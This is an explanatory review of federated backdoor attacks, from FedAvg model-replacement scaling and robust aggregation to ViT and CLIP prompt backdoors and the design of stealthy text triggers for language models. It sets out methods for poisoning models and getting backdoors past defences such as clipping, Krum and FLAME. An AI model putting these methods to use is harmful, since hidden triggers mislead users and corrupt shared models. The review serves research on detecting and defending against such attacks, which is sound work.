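# Federated backdoor attacks on language models: what carries over from vision transformers and what does not

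## What is a federated backdoor attack, and what do image and language transformers have in common?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Phones, hospitals or companies each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the changes to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server combines these changes into a new shared model. This keeps text messages and medical notes off the server, but it also means that nobody inspects what a participant trained on. A dishonest participant can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

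Much of the research on these attacks uses image classifiers, including, more recently, vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Language models use the same transformer design, but results on images may not all apply to text. Some of the attack depends only on what the two settings share, above all the averaging on the server, while the rest depends on what the input is made of, which the two kinds of model handle differently from the first layer on.

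### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method with phones in mind, and next-word prediction on a keyboard was one of their two motivating tasks. They call the participants clients. A round runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model, $w_t$.
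2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and arrives at its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends this version back, or equivalently the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which is its update.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the next round begins.

The averaging rule is FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

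where $n$ is the number of examples that the averaged clients hold together. Clients with more data count for more. If all hold the same amount, the rule is a plain mean.

FedAvg relies on every client starting the round from the same parameters $w_t$, because averaging networks that started from different parameters can fail. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, and the result performed badly. When the two networks started from the same values, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

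Clients' data also differ, since one person's messages do not represent everyone's. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Honest updates therefore point in somewhat different directions, which matters when a server tries to pick out a dishonest one.

### The backdoor and its measures

The same four terms describe backdoor attacks on image and text models. In the standard image example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a street-sign classifier to read stop signs as speed limits whenever they carried a particular sticker. For text, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) made a next-word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

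| | Street-sign classifier | Next-word predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the sticker | the phrase "pasta from Astoria is" |
| Target output | "speed limit" | "delicious" |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | share of stickered stop signs that the model reads as speed limits | share of texts ending in the phrase after which the model predicts "delicious" |
| Clean accuracy | share of ordinary signs that it reads correctly | share of ordinary next words that it predicts correctly |

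In symbols, if $\tilde D$ is a set of triggered inputs, $f$ the model and $\tau$ the target output,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in \tilde D \text{ with } f(x) = \tau}{|\tilde D|}$$

which is in substance the definition that Nguyen, Tuan and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, give in their survey. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy that looks untouched.

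Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little unless they are compared with the same model's results when trained without the attack. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, the target label was "bird", and a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the pictures were of birds. Their word predictor reached only about 20% clean accuracy even without an attack, because the next word is often hard to predict.

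An ordinary user may type the pasta phrase, so nobody has to tamper with the input to trigger the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor. They also built image versions, including one that makes the model label green cars as birds. A backdoor triggered by a patch of altered pixels works only if the attacker can alter the image when the model is in use.

### Ten clients, one of them malicious

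Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in every round, and one is malicious. Call the current shared model $G$ and the backdoored model that the attacker would like everyone to have $X$. Suppose also that training has nearly finished, so that the nine honest updates are small and roughly cancel. If the attacker simply trains $X$ and submits it, the server computes

$$G + \tfrac{1}{10}(X - G)$$

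and the shared model moves a tenth of the way. If the backdoor needs some weight to rise from 2.0 to 3.0, the weight lands at 2.1. (A tenth of the change in weights need not mean a tenth of the ASR, since networks are not linear.) Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this naive attack does poorly: averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution, and later rounds soon erase what is left.

Their alternative, model replacement, undoes the division in advance. The attacker multiplies its change by ten, submits $G + 10(X - G)$, and the average comes out at $X$ plus whatever remains of the honest updates. In the example the attacker reports 12.0 for the weight, nine honest clients report about 2.0, and the mean is 3.0. The general form is

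$$\tilde L \approx \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) + G$$

where $\tilde L$ is the submitted model, $n$ is here the number of clients in the system, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the shared model. With ten clients and $\eta = 1$ the factor is ten. The approximation leans on the honest updates cancelling, so it holds best late in training.

A single malicious submission in one round raised the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, for both images and words, without hurting the main task. Neither model was a transformer. The image classifier was a convolutional network, and the word predictor was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The arithmetic of replacement doesn't depend on the architecture, but the architecture might affect how long the backdoor lasts afterwards.

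The method makes the update ten times as long as it would otherwise be, measured by its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, measured how much such an update stands out. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier with thirty clients per round, and in most rounds 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. They then capped every update's norm at 3, so that one client in thirty could shift the average by at most 0.1. The cap stopped most of the attack and barely affected performance on the main task.

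Bagdasaryan and colleagues had argued that a server cannot count on spotting such updates. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result, not each client's part in it. And when honest clients hold very different data, their updates vary so much that an unusual one is weak evidence of an attack. Secure aggregation does constrain the server, though Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough without revealing them. How much honest updates vary depends on the data. On the handwritten digits, they varied little enough for a cap on update length to work.

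### Who the attacker is

"Federated backdoor attack" covers at least three situations, and a result from one says little about the others.

The attacker described above is a malicious client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that it controls its device's training data, training procedure and submitted weights, and can change all of these from round to round. It does not control the server or the other clients. Papers differ on what data those other clients hold. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, only the attacker had pictures with the trigger feature. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, which can retrain the model to give the right answer. This makes the backdoor harder to maintain, and is probably more realistic in many deployments.

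An honest client may also train on poisoned data that someone has planted in its records. It follows the training instructions and doesn't scale up its update, so averaging with other clients' updates dilutes the backdoor. In a word-prediction task with some 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor. For data poisoning alone, they give 400 clients in their introduction and 2.5% of all clients, about 2,000, alongside their results. The two figures don't agree, but by either one, an attacker who can only poison data needs at least 50 times as many clients as one who also controls the updates.

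The malicious server is a newer concern. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) consider a company that runs the server for a federated medical question-answering model and wants the model to recommend a particular clinic when a user asks a certain kind of question. The server follows the protocol and never sees the clients' records. It reconstructs approximate training text from the updates and uses that text to plant the backdoor in the finished model just before release. The attack success rate was close to 100% across several models and subjects.

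The reconstruction makes the attack harder to notice. In a preliminary test with four clients, Zhu and colleagues compared sources of poisoning data, using another language model to grade answers out of ten. Data from the clients' own distribution gave an attack success rate of 95% and a score of 7.47 on ordinary questions, against 7.69 for the unpoisoned model. Machine-written substitutes gave a success rate of 93%, but the score on ordinary questions fell to 4.67, a drop users would notice. A public medical dataset gave a success rate of only 32%. These results don't show whether a backdoor survives averaging, because the attacker is the server, which adds the backdoor after the last average. A better averaging rule would not help, because the server is also responsible for applying it.

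Few studies have so far examined malicious clients in federated learning with large language models. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for this setting, describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored. Its experiments adapt poisoning methods that other researchers designed for centralised training.

### Rules that replace the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule which merely adds up the updates with fixed weights can tolerate even one participant that sends arbitrary values. FedAvg is such a rule. Robust aggregation is the general name for the replacements, and three of them recur throughout the literature:

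- Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a bound $M$ to length $M$ before averaging, by dividing it by $\max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert/M)$.
- The coordinate-wise median, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses, takes the middle one of the clients' values for each parameter separately.
- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps the one submission that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and discards all the others.

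In the ten-client example, the median of nine values near 2.0 and one of 12.0 is about 2.0, and Krum would never pick the 12.0, so both methods defeat crude model replacement. But both also discard much of what honest clients contribute. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor using the median with no attacker present, its accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%. Krum has a worse problem because it was designed to stop participants who wreck training, which a backdoor attacker does not want to do. Krum can select a backdoored model that happens to lie close to the shared one, and that model then becomes the new shared model, with no averaging to weaken the backdoor.

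Clipping is the gentlest of the three. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that it cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The same numerical bound left accuracy at 60% to 70% for three word-prediction backdoors in Reddit comments. This difference is not enough to conclude that text backdoors are tougher, because the same bound can be tight for one network and loose for another, depending on how long the honest updates are. In the same experiments, backdoor accuracy on a second text dataset, of short messages labelled by sentiment, fell to about 43% under a somewhat looser bound, roughly midway between the image and Reddit results.

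### Patches and words

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for translation. It turns its input into a sequence of tokens, represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, in which every position draws information from other positions in the same sequence. Each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The model compares each query with all the keys and uses the results as weights for averaging the values:

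$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images with as few modifications as possible. Its model, ViT, cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $P \times P$ patches, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ tokens. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. The layers that process these tokens are those of a standard transformer, so anything a backdoor does inside the attention layers could in principle happen in either kind of model.

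Image and language transformers differ in their first layer. A 16-by-16 patch in three colours is a list of 768 numbers, $x_p$, which the ViT multiplies by a trained matrix $E$ to get the patch embedding $x_pE$. Changing the pixels by a small amount $\delta$ changes the embedding by $\delta E$, which is also small. A language model uses a vocabulary of word pieces, about 37,000 in Vaswani and colleagues' English–German system. Each piece has an index, and its embedding is the row of a table at that index. This lookup is also a matrix product, with a vector that has a 1 at the index and 0 everywhere else. But no valid input lies between two such vectors, so a word piece can't be changed slightly, only replaced by another piece with a different row.

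The word table also affects training. All honest clients keep adjusting $E$ because every patch of their images passes through it, whereas each row of the word table belongs to one word. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that word embeddings made up 94% of the weights in their predictor and that clients update only the rows for words in their own data. If a trigger is rare, few clients update its rows after the attack, which is how they explain why their text backdoors did not show the initial dip that their image backdoors did. The rows are less separate in models that also use the table to score possible next words, as Vaswani and colleagues' model does, because every prediction then uses every row.

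Image and language transformers also differ in how they produce output. A ViT classifier processes the whole image at once and assigns it one label from a fixed list, whereas a text-generating model predicts one token at a time. In the text model, a mask stops each position from attending to later ones.

### How clients adapt a large language model

Few clients could train a large language model from scratch, so federated work concentrates on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Federated Large Language Models*). Even fine-tuning means sending billions of parameters back and forth if every weight may change.

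LoRA (low-rank adaptation), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, makes the traffic manageable. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and learns only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the stored result of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In the federated version, the clients send only $A$ and $B$, and the server averages each matrix separately, which is not quite the same as averaging the corrections $BA$.

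Clients often train on instructions paired with desired answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) named this instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They further trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions, and found that it became much better at kinds of task it had not seen. Each client supplies both the request and the full reply, so a malicious client can choose whole sentences as its target output, while an attacker on an image classifier can only choose from a list of labels.

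## What have experiments on vision transformers shown?

A ViT turns each patch of an image into one token, so an attacker can set one token without changing the others by overwriting exactly one patch. Much of the backdoor research on ViTs builds on this. In most of the federated experiments described here, however, the ViT's own weights stay fixed and clients train a small set of added parameters, so the attack is rather different.

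### How one patch can dominate attention

Suppose a ViT cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches, and a pattern $t$ replaces one of them. The first layer turns $t$ into $tE$ and adds a vector that marks its position. A ViT classifier also puts an extra token, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. This token gathers information from the patches through attention, and the model computes the label from the token's final vector.

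An attention layer compares the classification token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens. If every score is equal, the softmax gives each token a weight of 1/197, about 0.5%. If the trigger's score is higher than all the others by 6, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+196} \approx 0.67$$

and two thirds of what the classification token takes in at that layer comes from a single patch. Real ViTs have many such layers, each with several sets of queries and keys, so this is a simplification. But an attacker who knows the model can compute which small change to each pixel would raise the score, make that change, and repeat until the patch receives most of the attention. Training on triggered images with the target label then ties the patch to that label.

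BadViT, one of the earlier attacks that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested in *PASTA*, maximises attention in this way. The result is visible in an attention map, which shows how much weight each patch receives. One defence therefore blacks out the patch with the most attention and classifies the rest of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this cut the success rate of an attack that used an unoptimised patch from 99.93% to 3.01%. BadViT's success rate fell only from 99.85% to 98.42%, so the defence is not reliable.

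### Moving the trigger

The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download, rather than contributing updates as a federated client, so no averaging weakens the backdoor. Only what the experiments reveal about the architecture carries over to the federated case.

Attackers usually put the trigger in the same place during training and in use. Liu and colleagues moved it, and measured the attack success rate at each of $n$ positions:

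$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ASR}_i$$

TRE stands for "trigger radiating effect", their name for a trigger that also works away from the place where the model learned it.

They first trained a small convolutional network (CNN) on CIFAR-10 with a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels and tested the trigger at all 900 positions. The attack's success rate averaged around 10%, about what one would expect with ten classes if the trigger had no effect. They then fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet with a trigger that filled the central patch, and tested the trigger in all 196 patches. Success averaged 99.30% when the trigger replaced the patch's pixels and 79.76% when it was a much fainter pattern added to them. The attack worked less well in the four corners. When the model had learned a faint trigger in the top-left corner, the trigger worked well only in that corner's row and column.

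Liu and colleagues credit self-attention, which connects every patch with every other, but part of the explanation may be how they moved the triggers. They moved the CNN's trigger one pixel at a time but the ViT's trigger by a whole patch. A pattern that replaces one whole patch has the same $tE$ wherever it is placed, and only the position vector differs. A shift of five pixels to the side would split the pattern between two patches and change both embeddings, but the experiment did not include such shifts. It therefore shows only that ViT backdoors tolerate moves by whole patches.

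The two networks also differed in their data and pretraining. A further test on ImageNet with a larger pretrained CNN, ResNet-18, removes some of that doubt, because the averages were only 5.04% and 7.52% for two trigger sizes. But that test used triggers learned in the top-left corner, where the ViT also did worse.

### Making it faint

A stronger trigger works in more positions. When Liu and colleagues raised the norm of the added pattern from 0.5 to 4, average success across positions rose from 67.01% to 98.89%. Training with the trigger in either of two positions also raised success by about ten points on average, unless both positions were corners.

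PASTA, their own attack, is designed to get the same reach from a faint trigger. Training places the trigger at several positions and alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. It rewards successful attacks and penalises changes to the pixels and the attention map. Across four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a ten-class subset of ImageNet), the attack's success rate averaged 99.13% over all positions. Clean accuracy fell from 77.34% to 73.38% on ImageNet and changed by less than a point on the other three.

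BadViT's success rate, averaged over positions, also exceeded 99.8%, so PASTA's advance is achieving this without an obvious patch. On ImageNet, PASTA changed the image by a norm of 2.3, compared with 209 for BadViT and 39 for the ordinary patch. The study claims an average 144-fold improvement in pixel visibility across its comparisons.

The paper's abstract reports an 18.68-fold improvement for attention maps, but its results section reports 18.02-fold. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary patch disturbed the attention map less than PASTA did.

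PASTA's triggered images had nearly the same attention maps as clean ones, which complicates the account of a patch that draws the model's attention to itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how the model picks up the trigger. Their maps average over the parallel sets of queries and keys in each layer, which could hide a change in just one set. A ViT can therefore have a working backdoor without an obvious change in its averaged attention.

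### Federated attacks through CLIP's prompts

CLIP, from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training placed matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors $P$ and freezes both encoders:

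$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(P,c)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder and $c$ is a class. In federated prompt tuning, clients train $P$ on their own images and send only $P$, a tiny fraction of the model, to the server.

A malicious client can still bring a triggered image and the target class together in two ways. It can train $P$ so that the target's text vector moves towards triggered images, but this change has to survive averaging. It can also optimise the trigger $\delta$ so that $f(x+\delta)$ moves towards the target's text vector. The server never receives $\delta$, so no aggregation rule can dilute it.

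*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) and *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) all combine the two methods.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | faint noise over the whole image | faint noise | a 32-by-32-pixel patch in one corner |
| Datasets | eight | five | three |
| Malicious clients | 10% to 40% in one experiment; no share given for the main results | 25% | one of 20 |
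| Attack success | 68% to 99.5% (ViT encoder, non-IID data) | 16% to 94% | 90% to 99.98% (text prompts, averaged over nine aggregation rules) |
| Clean accuracy | at most 4.3 points lower than without the attack, on six datasets with a usable baseline | at most 3 points lower than without the attack | 0.8 to 5.8 points lower than under the strongest rival attack |

The datasets cover everyday objects, flowers, pets, aircraft, textures, satellite pictures and human actions. Attack success varied a good deal between them. With the ViT encoder, Zhang and colleagues reached 99.52% on satellite pictures but only 68.22% on pets. For two datasets, their table of non-IID results repeats the untuned model's accuracy where it should give the accuracy of the tuned but unattacked model, so the attack's effect on accuracy there is unknown.

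Differences in datasets don't fully explain the gap between the two 2025 studies. On the same flower dataset, Zhang and colleagues report 95% success and Khan and colleagues report 42%. On pets, they report 68% and 16%, respectively. One possible reason is that malicious clients in Zhang and colleagues' attack privately average their triggers and share the result, while each malicious client in Khan and colleagues' attack uses its own trigger. The proportion of malicious clients may also differ. When Zhang and colleagues varied this proportion, success approached 100% in most cases once more than 20% of clients were malicious.

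Zhang and colleagues also ran their attack on a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a CNN, ResNet-50. This is a cleaner comparison of architectures than the one with moved triggers, because the datasets and the attack stay the same. Averaged over the eight datasets, the attack's success rate with non-IID data was about 88% for the ViT and 81% for the CNN. When all clients drew on the same distribution, it was about 83% for the ViT and 85% for the CNN, so neither encoder was consistently easier to attack.

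### When the trigger does half the work

Zhai and colleagues used the fewest malicious clients and reported the highest attack success. Each of their 20 clients had five classes that no other client had, and every client took part in all 20 rounds. The image encoder was a frozen ViT-B/16, which divides each image into 16-pixel patches, and the trigger covered four of the 196 patches.

Before federated training begins, the attacker optimises the patch against the frozen encoder so that the encoder places triggered images near the target class's text vector and they also resemble the target class in its intermediate layers. During training, the attacker keeps adjusting the patch to the current shared prompt and trains its own prompt on clean and triggered images. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the attack's average success rate over the nine aggregation rules was 90.36%, compared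 with 19.81% for the strongest earlier attack.

Zhai and colleagues then took the attack apart on the same dataset:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Random patch | 21.32% |
| Optimised patch, with no poisoned prompt | 49.75% |
| Optimised patch and poisoned prompt | 90.36% |

In the middle row, about half the triggered images went to the target class although nobody had tampered with the training. A pattern that fools an honestly trained model is usually called an adversarial patch rather than a backdoor, and it needs no malicious client. The poisoned prompt accounts for the other 40 points or so of the 90% attack success rate, so that rate overstates what the malicious client achieved through the server. Any comparison with an unattacked model has to use the same optimised trigger.

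This also helps explain why the defences did so badly. Across all datasets and prompt types, the attack's average success rate stayed between 96.6% and 98.3% under every aggregation rule, including Krum and FLAME, which groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise. Part of the attack never reaches the server, and the rest needs only a modest change to the prompt. In a two-dimensional projection of the clients' prompts, the malicious prompt lay almost on top of the honest average, which is the kind of submission Krum favours.

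### Filtering by what the images look like to CLIP

SABRE-FL, the defence that Khan and colleagues built against their own attack, tries to detect the poisoned images used to train a prompt instead of the poisoned prompt itself. Even a trigger too faint to see has to move the image's vector in CLIP, or it would not change the label. They trained a detector on Caltech101 pictures to tell clean image vectors from triggered ones, and applied it to five other datasets. In each round, clients send their image vectors along with their prompts, and the server drops the clients with the most flagged vectors.

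With a quarter of the clients malicious, the results were:

| Dataset | No defence | Coordinate-wise median | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 28.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 79.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

These are attack success rates. SABRE-FL's clean accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the undefended model's. It beats FLAME by a large margin only on aircraft, and it requires more than FLAME does. The server needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients to set how many to drop. It also needs information about each client's images that ordinary federated learning would keep private, and it relies on clients to send the vectors of the images they trained on.

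SABRE-FL's detector was trained and tested on the same kind of noise trigger. Zhai and colleagues mention SABRE-FL among anomaly-detection defences but do not test it. Their patch is designed to move image vectors a long way, so a detector of this kind might catch it, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Averaging a whole ViT

The federations in all three of these studies average prompts. The evidence on federations that train every weight of a ViT comes from an unreviewed preprint, *Multi-Patch Grid Attack*, by Sudheer, Deepak and colleagues. Ten simulated hospitals, two of them malicious, train a ViT to classify brain scans with three tumour types. The model has about 850,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth of the standard ViT-Base, and divides a 64 by 64 image into 64 patches. The trigger is four bright squares, each filling one corner patch, and a thin cross through the middle.

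After 40 rounds, the model classified 94.13% of triggered scans as the target tumour, compared with 27.41% for a model trained without the attack. Clean accuracy was 86.13%, compared with 86.30% without the attack. With one malicious client instead of two, the attack success rate fell to 53%. In a separate run, the malicious clients stopped after round 25, and after fifteen more rounds with only honest clients, the success rate had fallen only from 95.5% to 87%.

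The reported success rates are unreliable, though. Without a defence, the rate is 94.13%, 97.33% or 100%, depending on the table. Under trimmed mean, a rule that discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, it is 71% in one table and 99% in another.

Sudheer and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the match between the corner squares and the patch grid. Their results for each part of the trigger give little support for this, because the squares alone reached 91.5%, while the cross alone, whose thin lines run through many patches and fill none, reached 94%. A better test would shift the squares off the grid and change nothing else. The comparison with older attacks is also odd. A single-patch trigger reached only 21% in their federation, below the rate they report for a model with no backdoor. Liu and colleagues got nearly 100% from such a trigger, though on larger,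 pretrained ViTs outside a federation.

Two of these five studies train whole ViTs, and only the preprint does so in a federation. The other three concern CLIP prompts. Only Zhang and colleagues report federated results for a ViT and a CNN side by side, and both encoders are frozen. Most of the older federated image attacks that these papers cite come from work on CNNs, as Sudheer and colleagues point out. Those results are still useful for understanding the arithmetic of averaging, but they are not evidence about patches or attention.

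### What the image results take for granted

Every optimised trigger in these studies depends on pixel values being continuous or nearly continuous. Hundreds of small steps can turn random noise into a trigger, and the image stays valid as long as the pixel values stay in range. An attacker working with text has to search among separate words instead.

The attacks also assume a fixed list of labels, from which the attacker picks a target in advance. This is true even for CLIP, which has a text encoder but uses it only to represent class names. Zhai and colleagues optimise their patch directly towards the target's name, which would be harder if the desired output were a paragraph with many acceptable wordings.

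An attacker can also put the same trigger on any image, because a patch in the corner leaves the rest of the picture unchanged and doesn't have to fit with what the image shows. Researchers can therefore stamp one pattern on thousands of test images and report a single success rate. In practice, adding the trigger may be easy with an uploaded file and much harder with images from a hospital scanner.

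Finally, several of the attacks rely on changes too small to see. Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. A backdoor can use a visible trigger, as the bright squares on the brain scans show, but faint changes have to reach the model intact to work. Liu and colleagues tested this by blurring images before classification. On the ten-class ImageNet subset, the stronger of two blurs cut the success of a single PASTA patch from 100% to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-10, the same blur left success at 18% to 28% with one patch and 61% to 82% with ten copies of the patch in each image.

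## Why can an image trigger not be copied into text, and what takes its place?

Many image triggers are improved in small steps and hidden by keeping the change to the image small. Neither method works in text, because an attacker can only exchange one token for another. Text backdoors are still possible because a trigger doesn't have to be optimised. Training can tie almost any recognisable pattern to the target output, so the attacker needs a pattern that the model learns easily and people overlook.

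### Searching without a slope

An attacker optimises an image trigger in small steps that follow the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, which shows how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each pixel. The loss is low when the model gives the target output. In a language model, the gradient exists only for the token's embedding, and a small step away from that embedding nearly always ends at a vector that belongs to no token.

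Suppose the attacker decides to try every possibility instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token trigger can take

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

forms. At a thousand per second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years. But the count alone isn't what makes text difficult. A 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 values with 256 levels each, which gives more than $10^{1849}$ possible patches, and attackers optimise those routinely. They never have to list them because the gradient gives a direction at every step.

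Text attackers therefore use the gradient to guess which exchange would help. If $e_{cur}$ is the embedding of the current trigger token and $e_i$ that of a candidate, the estimated change in the loss is

$$(e_i - e_{cur})^T\,\nabla_{e_{cur}}\mathcal{L}$$

For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0), and the gradient is (2, −1). A candidate at (−1, 1) scores −3, so it should lower the loss, while one at (1, 1) scores +1 and should raise it. A third at (−4, 0) has the best score, −8, but it is also the furthest from the current token, and the formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate over that distance, which it may not.

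*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using the formula only to draw up a shortlist. The method puts each shortlisted word into real examples, measures the actual loss, and repeats the search from the best word. An attacker could test the whole vocabulary for a single-word trigger, so the shortlist matters more as triggers get longer.

On film reviews, with "positive" as the target label, the search found words such as "beautifully", "wonderful" and "stunning". These words presumably push even an unpoisoned classifier towards "positive". Part of the attack's success may therefore come from a weakness that existed before the poisoning, as with the optimised patches against CLIP.

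Some attackers avoid the search by editing the trigger's embedding directly, which makes the problem continuous again. Li and colleagues rule this out because their attacker can only supply training data. A malicious federated client can edit the embedding, and doing so mainly affects how long a backdoor lasts.

### What counts as a small change

Image attackers can guarantee that no pixel changes by more than 8 of 255 levels, but limiting the number of changed words doesn't limit the change in a text's meaning. In the restaurant review "The soup was cold by the time it reached our table," replacing "cold" with "hot" changes one word and reverses the complaint. Rewriting the review as "When the soup reached our table, it was cold" rearranges the whole sentence but keeps its meaning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that a word has a grammatical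 function, while a single pixel has no particular meaning. Researchers therefore judge stealth by several measures, none of which is enough alone.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Awkward insertions raise perplexity, but rewriting can lower it below that of the original text. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary instructions had an average perplexity of 19.12, while versions rewritten as a series of steps by their attack, BadStyle, had 10.75. A filter that looks only for awkward text would pass the rewritten versions, but one that also looks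 for unusually smooth text might catch them. The figures depend on which model does the scoring, so values from different papers are not comparable.

Grammar checkers give less consistent results. Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, reports that one caught almost 100% of triggers made from meaningless tokens such as "cf". But when Li and colleagues inserted a similar token into film reviews, the average grammar-error score rose only from 3.75 to 3.85, and in news articles it fell from 1.55 to 1.22. Sun doesn't say how many clean sentences the checker flagged. If clean reviews contain several errors each, a checker that catches every trigger may also reject most clean text.

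Rewriting can also change a text's meaning, which affects the attack success rate. Li and colleagues tested attacks that use ChatGPT to rewrite offensive tweets, with "non-toxic" as the target label. Two of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, which Li and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT's tendency to remove offensive terms. A classifier that labels a rewritten tweet non-toxic may therefore be correct, even though the result counts as a successful attack.

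Finally, a text trigger may turn up in ordinary writing. If a pattern occurs in one message in a thousand and a system handles 100,000 messages a day, the backdoor will fire about 100 times a day with no attacker involved. It can also fire without the pattern if the model has learned the trigger too loosely. The false-activation rate, the share of untriggered inputs that still produce the target output, covers both cases. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was any text that ChatGPT had rewritten. One model produced the target output for 98.5% of triggered inputs but also for 97.5% of ordinary ones, so the trigger made almost no difference despite the high attack success rate.

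### Letters and words

The soup review can carry a trigger at any of the five levels:

| Trigger level | The review with a trigger |
|---|---|
| Character | The soup was cold by the time it reached our tabel. |
| Word, rare | The soup was cf cold by the time it reached our table. |
| Word, common | The soup was honestly cold by the time it reached our table. |
| Sentence | The soup was cold by the time it reached our table. I watched this 3D movie. |
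| Syntax | When the soup reached our table, it was cold. |
| Style | Lo, the soup had waxen cold ere it came unto our table. |

Whether a model can recognise "tabel" depends on how it splits text into tokens. A model with a fixed vocabulary of whole words gives every unknown spelling the same "unknown" token, so it can't distinguish this misspelling from any other. A model that uses word pieces splits "tabel" into pieces in its vocabulary and has to link that particular sequence with the target.

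Sun tested this on BERT, a transformer often fine-tuned to classify text, using SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attack success rate was 92.13% for character triggers and 100% for word and sentence triggers. Clean accuracy fell from 92.85% to about 92% in all three cases. Sun attributes the lower success of character triggers to the difficulty of changing letters without changing the meaning.

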